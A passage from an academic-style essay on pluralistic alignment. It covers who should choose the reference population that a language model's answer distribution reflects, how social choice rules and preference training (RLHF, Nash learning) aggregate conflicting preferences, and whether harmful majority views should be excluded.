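| OpinionQA | 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys, with answers for 60 demographic groups | US adults, 2017 to 2021 | Everyone outside the United States |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with answer percentages for each country | Respondents to Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey | Countries that the surveys skipped; any breakdown within a country |
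| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 21 models, with ratings of the responses | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | People who don't write English or don't take paid online studies |
| Community Alignment | Almost 200,000 comparisons of model responses, in five languages | More than 3,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Everyone else, including all of Africa and East Asia |

PRISM and Community Alignment are good evidence of what people want from an assistant, but they don't directly supply the P_H(y | x, g) that a distributional target needs, because a preference for a response is different from an opinion on the question.

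PRISM is also limited because participants wrote their own prompts, so few prompts have ratings from more than one person. To address this, Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected ratings from at least ten people for each of more than 2,500 prompts. Ten raters are enough to show that people disagree but too few to show in what proportions, because the margin of error is about 31 percentage points.

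### The developer as chooser

Better data would not settle who gets to choose the reference population. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, gives three criteria for judging whether someone's use of power is legitimate: a fair process, accountability, and openness. The criteria are meant to help Claude recognize power grabs, but they work just as well for judging who should choose a reference population, including whether Anthropic should.

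Developers currently do most of the choosing, and their published rules set no target distribution. OpenAI's rules are in its *Model Spec*, whose current version dates from October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's model may take a side when asked to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. This permission doesn't determine which side the model takes or how often, so it is the one place in the rules where a target distribution would fit without changing anything else.

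On political and social topics, Askell and colleagues want Claude to give balanced information by default and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also generally keep its political opinions to itself unless asked. This approach is close to Overton pluralism. They argue for it partly because Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

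Askell and colleagues concede that their approach isn't fully neutral between ethical positions. Where they can't be neutral, they aim for judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". That comes close to naming a reference population, but they don't identify the stakeholders or say how many of them must be comfortable with a judgment.

Developers do well on openness. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a public target helps people tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature. Researchers have used published rules this way. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' rules, mainly by having each model grade its own responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier Anthropic constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. *Stress-Testing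 Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. In the scenarios where models disagreed most, five OpenAI models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break OpenAI's rules frequently, and some of those rules contradicted each other. So even a developer with undisputed authority to set the rules would not fully determine what its model does.

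Accountability is the weak point, because anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec but OpenAI staff decide whether to approve it. Public interest in people with such jobs is growing. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, profiled the ethicists who shape Claude's values for the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. A reader who objects to the ethicists' views can complain or switch products, but can't vote them out. OpenAI describes decisions about what is helpful and safe as "inherently value-laden", so technical expertise doesn't give its staff a special claim to make them.

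### What the even-handedness tests measure

Both companies have also published tests of political bias, which show more precisely what standard they have in mind. Anthropic's test, released in November 2025, consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same task from opposite sides, such as one essay for the Democratic position on healthcare and one for the Republican position. A grading model checks whether the two responses are equally thorough and engaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%.

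The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked. Llama 4's score depends partly on whether the grader counts such an evasion as unequal treatment.

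OpenAI's October 2025 test for political bias gives its models about 500 prompts with different political slants. It mostly penalizes a model for expressing political opinions as its own, echoing a user's heated language, or covering only one side of a contested topic. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a press report, objects that OpenAI never defines bias.

Neither test involves a reference population. A model could get full marks on Anthropic's test whether the public splits 50/50 or 95/5, because the test compares the quality of two responses and doesn't measure how many people hold each view. It is closest to a test of steerable pluralism, since each prompt specifies which side the model should take.

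Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard called maximum equal approval, under which as many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. Suppose 80% of residents want some expansion of car-free streets and 20% want none. If 80% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents approve of one answer, it has the approval of 72% of all residents. Suppose 60% of each side approve of another answer. Stray's definition favors the second answer, although fewer residents approve of it.

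All these standards treat sides equally, so they have the same problem as equal weights. If the two sides are "expand" and "keep", the 20% who want no change get half of a balanced answer. If "expand" is divided into its two versions, that 20% get a third. Whoever decides what the sides are therefore has much control over what counts as balance, and a view that belongs to neither major party may not count as a side at all. A target distribution based on individuals avoids this, since splitting one position doesn't change how many people hold the others.

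### Customers and users

AI companies leave some of the choice to others. Askell and colleagues want Claude to generally go along when *operators*, the businesses that build products on it, change its default behavior on political topics. OpenAI similarly ranks whose instructions take priority. Its 2026 post on the Model Spec lists objectivity among the defaults that developers and users can override, but only with an explicit instruction. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with the previous one and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. A customer could set a distribution under these rules, although the rules don't set one themselves.

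For a simulated survey, the customer should choose the reference population, because the customer knows which population the study is about and bears the consequences of a bad choice. The customer's only duty to outsiders is to state the reference population along with the results.

The case for letting someone choose the target is weaker when other people read the answers. A news site could set its assistant's target to match its own subscribers, and a visitor would have no way of knowing. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover products that other companies build on its models.

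Users who choose for themselves avoid this problem, because they consent to what they get. But many would choose people like themselves, which would produce the agreeable assistant that Vishwarupe and colleagues warn about. Users also rarely choose explicitly. In Anthropic's sample, about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Most political influence therefore comes through ordinary answers, where the developer's default applies because the user never thought to change it.

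### Governments

An elected government can claim a mandate that no company has, and it can enforce its decision. The United States has set requirements as a buyer. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, limits federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

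This standard requires neutrality and disclosure but doesn't specify how often a model should give each answer. It might rule out some target distributions. A model that argues for broad expansion in half its responses takes a political position in each one of those, even if its responses as a whole match public opinion. A vendor could perhaps comply by publishing the target, since the order accepts disclosure of a model's specifications.

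The order binds only agencies, but a developer that sells one model to everybody has little reason to make a separate version for agencies. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic highlighted Claude's political neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

The main objection is that governments have a stake in the answers. A ruling party benefits if the assistants that citizens consult treat its positions as neutral. The order's own example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president's opponents largely support. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services go further by requiring content to uphold "core socialist values", which on some political questions amounts to specifying one correct answer. Elections and courts hold the US government to account, but an executive order takes effect without first going through either.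 Governments can more easily justify requiring developers to disclose a target than choosing one themselves.

### Panels of the public

The remaining candidate is the public, or a sample of it. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

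About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched the one Anthropic was using at the time. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than a comparison model trained on Anthropic's, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

They did not produce a distribution, though. An algorithm sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and a statement was included only if it had support in both. Proposals that put the common good above individual liberty failed this test, as did proposals for the reverse. The procedure discarded the information about disagreement that a target distribution needs, although the votes could have supplied it.

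OpenAI has moved in the same direction more cautiously. When it published the first Spec in 2024, it said it would seek out "globally representative stakeholders", including policymakers, institutions and experts. In 2025 it had more than 1,000 people from several countries rank model responses to contested prompts, compared their rankings with the Spec, and revised some passages where they differed. Constantin reports that with the October 2026 version, OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree. An open invitation attracts people who already care about the subject, so the replies are useful for finding mistakes but can't show what the public thinks.

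Panels have a fairer process than any other chooser, especially if organizers select members by lot and give them time to hear from experts and one another. But they lack power. In both experiments, the company picked the questions, recruited the participants and decided what to do with the results. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from its experiment to Claude's constitution, but it had no obligation to. A sample of Americans also has no obvious authority over an assistant that people use in 159 countries.

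A panel's lack of power is easier to fix than the other choosers' defects. A company could promise in advance to adopt the panel's decision or explain publicly why it won't, but it can't make itself elected, and a government can't stop having a stake in the outcome. The panel would need to settle only the few questions that determine all the targets: which population counts, whether anyone gets extra weight, and how often to repeat the survey. These are simple enough for a group of ordinary people to settle in a few weekends, before anyone knows which answers will benefit.

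## Turning conflicting preferences into one distribution

A survey that asks each person for a single answer yields a target distribution directly. With comparisons of model responses, such as those in Community Alignment, somebody has to choose a rule that turns the comparisons into probabilities, and the response a person would like best may not be among those compared. A panel that chose the reference population could reasonably choose the rule too. Different rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences into one decision, can produce very different targets for the same people.

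Two invented populations of 100 people show how much the rules can differ. Everyone ranks three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt from best to worst.

- In the *cyclic population*, 40 people rank A, B, C; 35 rank B, C, A; and 25 rank C, A, B.
- In the *compromise population*, 45 people rank A, B, C; 35 rank B, C, A; and 20 rank C, B, A.

The *margin* of one response over another is the number of people who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other.

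| Comparison | Cyclic population | Compromise population |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 65 to 35, margin 30 | B wins 55 to 45, margin 10 |
| B against C | B wins 75 to 25, margin 50 | B wins 80 to 20, margin 60 |
| C against A | C wins 60 to 40, margin 20 | C wins 55 to 45, margin 10 |

In the cyclic population, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each person's ranking is consistent. In the compromise population, B is nobody's last choice, and majorities prefer B to both A and C, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*.

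### Five rules, two populations

| Rule | Cyclic population (A / B / C) | Compromise population (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Borda count | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Population-proportional alignment | 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.375 / 0.458 / 0.167 |

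*Plurality* chooses the response that the most people rank first. A response with more than half the first choices always wins, but the method ignores how people rank the other responses. In the compromise population, it chooses A, which 55 people rank last.

The *Borda count* gives a response two points for each first place and one for each second place. In the cyclic population, A gets 2 × 40 + 25 = 105 points, B gets 40 + 2 × 35 = 110, and C gets 35 + 2 × 25 = 85. Borda rewards broad acceptability, and it never chooses a response that everybody ranks below some other response. But it can overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of five people choosing a color. Three rank blue, red, green, and two rank red, green, blue. Red wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five like blue best. If green were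 not on the list, blue would win.

Plurality and Borda each produce a winner, so a model that followed either one would always give the same response. *Random dictatorship* produces a distribution by picking one person at random and using that person's first choice. If everyone is equally likely to be picked, each response's probability equals its share of first choices. The targets in earlier sections that copy a population's split, such as 50/30/20 on car-free streets, are random dictatorships.

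A *maximal lottery* is a distribution that no other distribution beats. To compare two distributions, draw one response from each and look up the margin between them, then average over many draws. In the cyclic population, a lottery with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C must have an average margin of at least zero against each response:

- against A: 20 p_C − 30 p_B ≥ 0
- against B: 30 p_A − 50 p_C ≥ 0
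- against C: 50 p_B − 20 p_A ≥ 0

Only 0.50/0.20/0.30 satisfies all three. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

These numbers are not population shares. B has 35 first choices and gets 0.20, while C has 25 and gets 0.30. In the compromise population, B gets all the probability and A gets none, although 45 people rank A first. With only two responses and a 51/49 split, the maximal lottery gives the majority's response 100%. Apart from exact ties, it spreads probability only when majorities form a cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend it for language models partly because it always chooses a Condorcet winner where one exists and randomizes where there is none. It is unsuitable for a developer who wants a model to reflect the sizes of different camps.

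### Proportions from pairwise comparisons

Random dictatorship requires people's first choices, which pairwise comparisons may not reveal. Suppose a different 100 people consist of 25 who rank A, B, C; 20 who rank A, C, B; and 55 who rank B, C, A. Their pairwise margins are the same as the compromise population's, but B has 55 first choices instead of 35, and C has none instead of 20. A method that uses only the margins therefore can't distinguish the two populations.

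Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, get as close to the proportions as they can. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it in every comparison, so its share of first choices can't exceed its worst result in any comparison. If u_i stands for that worst result, their rule of *population-proportional alignment* gives response i the probability

π(i) = u_i / Σ_j u_j

In the cyclic population, the worst results are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. They add up to 1, so they must be the true shares, and the rule matches random dictatorship. In the compromise population, the worst results are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.20. They add up to 1.20, so dividing by 1.20 gives 0.375, 0.458 and 0.167.

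The rule guarantees every response at least 1/Σu of its share of first choices, which here is five sixths. A developer can compute this fraction from the comparisons alone and so knows how far off the target might be. The guarantee can become weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its share. They also prove that no rule can both guarantee each response some fraction of its share and always choose the Condorcet winner. In the compromise population, for example, choosing the Condorcet winner gives B all the probability and A none, even though some people rank A first.

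*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds a mixture in another way. It fits a small set of scoring functions, each with its own ranking of the responses, so that their combined choices reproduce the observed comparisons. If 65% of people prefer A to B, scoring functions with 65% of the weight should rank A above B. The developer can then use each function to train a coherent model, and the system can sample among those models. The developer doesn't need to sort people into groups beforehand. But a mixture that matched either of the two populations with identical margins would fit the comparisons perfectly, so the comparisons don't determine whether C should appear 20% of the time or never.

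### When one answer has several wordings

Elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce any number of paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose the candidates for the cyclic population include a paraphrase of A. Everyone ranks A and its paraphrase next to each other, and half of each group ranks the paraphrase above A.

Under plurality, A's 40 supporters split 20/20 between its two versions, so B wins with 35. The Borda winner changes from B to A, because each version of A now gets 155 points while B and C get 145 each. Population-proportional alignment now gives the two versions of A a combined 57% instead of 40%, because each has a worst result of 0.40 and together they make up 0.80 of a total of 1.40. Random dictatorship still gives A's position 40%, and the maximal lottery still gives it 50%.

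Real paraphrases are not perfect copies. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that a near-copy of a response can change a maximal lottery, no matter how close the copy is. For the Borda-like scoring in ordinary training, they describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between two responses. Grouping responses by the position they take before applying a rule requires a similar decision, but one that is easier for people to check.

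### Strategic answers

People who know the rule may misreport their preferences to get a better result. In the cyclic population, six of A's supporters can overturn the Borda result by moving B to last place in their rankings, which cuts B's score from 110 to 104 and leaves A ahead with 105.

Maximal lotteries are open to stranger tactics, such as helping your favorite by ranking it lower. Suppose ten of the 40 people who rank A, B, C report B, A, C instead. A's margin over B shrinks from 30 to 10, and the probabilities of A, B, and C change from 0.50, 0.20, and 0.30 to 0.625, 0.25, and 0.125. The ten get A, their true favorite, more often and C, their last choice, less often.

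Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, identified which rules avoid this problem. His theorem covers rules that turn rankings without ties into probabilities. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever raise their own expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. Every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules that let a single person determine the outcome and rules that limit the outcome to two responses fixed in advance.

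A corollary of Gibbard's theorem is that, with three or more responses, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that never give any probability to a response when there is another that everybody prefers. The corollary doesn't apply to two responses, because majority voting is then also strategy-proof. It also doesn't require everyone to have the same chance of being picked, which is a separate choice. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's theorem also implies that no strategy-proof rule always chooses the Condorcet winner.

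The ban on ties matters for language models because people often like two responses equally. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that once rankings can contain ties, no extension of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker definition of strategy-proofness.

Population-proportional alignment limits manipulation but doesn't eliminate it. However it votes, a group with share w of the first choices can't raise its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2, so a group of 40% can't get more than 70%. Under plurality or Borda, a group that size can sometimes get 100%. Manipulation is a minor concern with paid labelers who have no stake in a model's answers, but a serious one when a company invites the public to vote on how its assistant should treat a political question.

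### The rule inside ordinary preference training

Developers who train a model on comparisons are applying a voting rule whether or not they think of it that way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer first fits a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y) such that

P(a person prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

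Halpern and colleagues show that these scores put responses in the order of their Borda counts. This is because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. In the cyclic population, the scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. Training only to maximize the score would produce a model that always answers B. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from an earlier version of itself, can stop it before it reaches that point, but where it stops does not depend on how many people support each answer.

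The proof applies to a single prompt, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response. Real reward models use the same parameters for all responses, and Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that such a model can score one response below another even when everyone prefers the first. Some developers also replace each set of conflicting labels with the majority's choice before training. That changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the cyclic population, each response wins one contest, so all three tie.

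*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the score with comparisons between responses. The method can learn a preference model, which predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to another. The language model is then trained to produce responses that are preferred to those of an opponent, typically a version of the same model. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own distribution. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, and Halpern and colleagues state the conditions as a fixed prompt, a finite list of responses and no KL penalty.

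Nash learning can therefore produce a mixture of answers, but not a proportional one. When Kim and colleagues applied the methods to 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, RLHF and Nash learning both scored zero on proportionality. To compute the score, they divide each movie's probability by the share of people who ranked it first, then take the smallest result. A score of zero means that at least one movie that some people ranked first had zero probability.

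### A trained model as a randomly chosen labeler

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues study a training method they call anonymous RLHF, because it pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them. They prove that the trained model has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as a procedure that picks one labeler at random for each query and follows that labeler's choice. This result seems to contradict the link with Borda.

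The two results cover different models. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a logistic model of choices between two options, fitted to the pooled labels. Once deployed, it picks each option with the probability it has learned, with no further training to maximize a score and no KL penalty. They also assume that each person's utility is a linear function of fixed features of the responses, and that the same mix of queries appears in training and in use. The result doesn't cover the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF, Nash learning, or the usual penalized form of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

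The equivalence also holds only for total effects, not for each query. Suppose the queries are the three pairs in the cyclic population, in equal numbers. The fitted model chooses A over B 48% of the time, although 65% of people prefer A, and it chooses A over C 57% of the time, although only 40% prefer A. The two errors cancel because 48 + 57 and 65 + 40 both equal 105. Overall, A is therefore chosen as often as it would be with random labelers, and each person gets the same average utility. The result gives no assurance about any particular query, so it is not evidence that pooled training meets a target distribution prompt by prompt.

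If labelers always choose the option they prefer, and each is equally likely to see any query, the trained model has the same expected effect as a random dictatorship. That rule is strategy-proof, meaning no labeler can gain by misreporting a preference. If labelers instead choose less consistently when their preferences are weaker, the labels also reflect how strongly people feel, and every labeler gains by exaggerating.

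### The cost in average welfare

A rule can treat first choices fairly and still leave people worse off on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this cost. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that the user prefers y to z with probability

1 / (1 + e^−β(u(y) − u(z)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but with each user's own utilities. The number β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 5. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces.

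| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far the model moves | Distortion when the model must stay near an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β; at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 for large β | About β/2 for large β |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About β/2 for large β | About β/2 for large β |

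The analysis treats one prompt at a time and assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to the responses. Under those conditions DPO is equivalent to RLHF, so the two have the same distortion. The exact figure for Nash learning is

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 this is 2.53, so Nash learning guarantees at least 39% of the best possible average utility.

No method can beat that bound in general, because a single comparison per person says so little about how much people care. Suppose 20% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At β = 5, A wins about half its comparisons:

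0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

Every other response also wins about half of its comparisons, so A doesn't stand out by win rate, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

The exponential figure for RLHF depends on unusual data, in which the responses people compared are very different from those the earlier model tends to write. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that when the comparisons come from the same distribution as the earlier model's responses, the distortion of RLHF with a capped reward grows linearly with β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. For average welfare, a developer who collects fresh comparisons of the model's own responses has less reason to abandon RLHF than the 2025 results suggest, although this result doesn't make RLHF any more proportional.

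Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one would also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, this can be enough to identify how preferences vary across the population. The time people take to choose also gives some information about how strongly they feel.

### Proportionality, welfare and minorities

Proportionality is the right aim in a simulated survey because the answers don't affect anyone. The best way to achieve it is to ask people for their first choices instead of inferring them from comparisons. The conflict between proportionality and welfare arises when a model's responses serve the people who receive them.

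The compromise population shows how large the conflict can be. If a first choice is worth 1 to each person, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, always answering B gives an average of 0.675, the proportional target of 0.45/0.35/0.20 gives 0.51, and always answering A gives 0.45. C's supporters, the smallest group, also do better when the answer is always B, because they get 0.5 each time instead of an average of 0.375 from the proportional target. A proportional target can therefore preserve a minority's favorite answer and still leave that minority worse off.

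This depends on second choices having some value. If they are worth less than about 0.04, the proportional target gives a higher average than B. It also depends on a compromise being available. Suppose the only two options are to grant or refuse an exemption for disabled residents' cars. The 10% who need the exemption value it at 1 and refusal at 0, while the other 90% value refusal at 0.05 and the exemption at 0. Granting it gives an average utility of 0.10 and refusing it gives 0.045. Plurality, Borda and the maximal lottery all select refusal. A proportional target grants the exemption one time in ten, for an average of about 0.05, which is hardly better than always refusing. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in cases of this kind, a random dictatorship's average welfare can fall arbitrarily far below the best possible. The loss was limited in their four sets of real choices, which covered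 kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and model responses.

One proposal protects minorities directly by setting a floor, such as the welfare each person would get if the model chose at random, and then picking the model with the highest average welfare among those that let no one fall below it. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In a test on the preferences of 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset, anonymous RLHF, a random dictatorship, and a model that maximized average welfare each left some people worse off than random choice would. Setting a floor prevented those losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. The method needs an estimate of each person's preferences, including how strong they are, which anonymous comparisons don't provide.

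Making choices more proportional also measurably reduces how often people prefer them. On the movie rankings, Kim and colleagues' rule raised the proportionality score from 0 to 0.49, but people preferred its picks to randomly chosen movies only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter language model and ten favorite colors, the rule's proportionality score reached only 0.09, and simulated people preferred its answers over those of the original model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO. Any proportional target would cause some of this loss.

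A developer can avoid part of the conflict by giving different users different distributions. If half of users value only A and half value only B, any single distribution gives an average utility of 0.5, while a model that is told each user's group can give everyone 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash learning guarantee to every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-off group, the best fixed distribution would have given 1.28 times the average utility of ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 times that of the new method. The method requires information about each user's groups, though, and if group membership is unrelated to preferences, its worst-case guarantee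 is no better than that of Nash learning.

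## Limiting the target where people are wrong or views are harmful

Every rule for combining preferences takes the preferences as given. Under a proportional target, a false belief held by one resident in twenty would appear in one response out of twenty, and if half a population thinks wives should obey their husbands, half the responses would express that view.

The objection to this dates to the eighteenth century, when David Hume observed that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) applies this point to preference data. A person may pick one response over another out of deep commitment, whim or conformity, because they misread the options, or to steer the AI, and the record looks the same in every case. Collecting more records doesn't show which ones a model ought to follow.

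Researchers had this argument in 2021 over Delphi, a model that learned from annotators' judgments to say whether everyday actions were right or wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, described it as reporting facts of the form "people think abandoning babies is bad", not telling anyone how to behave. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that a system that gives moral judgments is prescribing behavior, wherever its data came from. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) extended the criticism to distributions, questioning whether a 70/30 split among annotators tells us anything about how a machine should act. In its example, an online experiment on self-driving cars, most participants would rather have a car run over business executives than homeless people, and overweight people than athletes, but nobody should program a car to follow those preferences.

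The objection applies to an assistant that speaks in its own voice, but not to a simulated survey, where the model only has to answer as a resident would. For the assistant, the developer needs a further premise, for example that a widely used assistant should voice each reasonable view in proportion to its support. That premise is defensible, but survey results can't establish it, and the word "reasonable" already limits which views the assistant should voice.

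### An objective floor

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) conclude that developers shouldn't align AI to aggregated preferences at all. They give three reasons. First, people's choices in the moment work against what they say they want. They ask for honesty and accuracy, then give higher ratings to responses that agree with them. Second, many common values conflict with what the major AI companies publicly stand for. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex relations. Third, values and institutions sustain each other. Paying bribes can be a sensible adaptation to a corrupt state, but an assistant that helps everyone do it makes the corruption harder to end.

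One proposal is a "non-negotiable floor" with four parts: competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, is the objective. The other three are constraints, so the model can't violate them to get a better result, and it declines if no answer satisfies all three. It may write a persuasive sales pitch but must not invent a customer's testimonial. It also must not exaggerate a treatment's prospects, even if false hope would help the patient stick to the treatment.

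Kazeev and Phan chose these four because each can be checked against something other than public opinion. Testers can compare a model's claims with reality, its advice with results, and its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. For lawfulness, they can check how predictably and impersonally a society applies its rules, which is different from obeying every statute.

They leave a lot open above the floor. Language, formality and date formats should follow the user. No outside check makes one side correct on growth versus conservation, or individualism versus collectivism, so they want the model to present the reasonable views or adapt to the user's culture. The dispute over car-free streets would mostly be this kind of question.

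### What the floor leaves undecided

Some of the evidence for the second premise measures what people think happens, not what they approve of. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. They also report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Many of these respondents may disapprove of the practices they describe. Better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe on the job is never justifiable. The third premise rests on research into institutions and culture, not on any measured effect of an AI system.

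A bigger problem is that the floor doesn't exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want it to. They leave a value open if no outside check settles it and both sides are compatible with accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. They say views on gender roles have no outside check. "Women should leave careers to men" makes no factual claim, and a person can hold it sincerely and express it legally. By their own test, this view should be left open, yet they treat reproducing a population's misogyny as a plain violation of the floor.

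Physical punishment of children raises the same difficulty. It is legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Evidence that it harms children makes it bad advice for a parent who wants a healthy child, but doesn't prove wrong a parent who cares more about obedience. Kazeev and Phan classify the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off.

The actual reason to exclude these views is a commitment to the equal standing of women and the safety of children. Developers should make that commitment and state it openly, but it is a moral value that can't be derived from any benchmark. Hume's point applies to the floor too, since being able to check accuracy doesn't show that a model should be accurate. Kazeev and Phan reply that the four parts of the floor help with almost any goal. That reply works well for accuracy but less well for honesty, because they accept that flattering illusions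 can do people good.

Someone therefore has to make moral judgments about what lies below the floor. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor with their reasons for it, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They don't say who should rule on a challenge; at present the developer does. Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid strong partisan stances on issues where Claude believes "reasonable people can disagree", so the training also shapes which issues those are. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, called for fair treatment of "significant viewpoints from reliable sources", which requires someone to judge both significance and reliability.

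*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) instead bases the limits on the system's role. It points out that annotators comparing responses usually apply standards for a good assistant, not their own preferences as users. Roles do explain why the limits vary. For example, it is acceptable for a simulated patient in a training exercise to insist that vaccines cause autism, but not for a pharmacy's assistant.

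### A window of reasonable answers

Sorensen and colleagues suggested a narrower remedy. They conceded that a proportional model will often express a common opinion even if it is harmful, and thought a window of reasonable answers, like the one in their definition of Overton pluralism, might reduce the problem. The developer keeps the answers inside the window W, drops the rest, and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1:

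T(y) = P_H(y | x) / Σ_{z in W} P_H(z | x) for y in W, and T(y) = 0 otherwise

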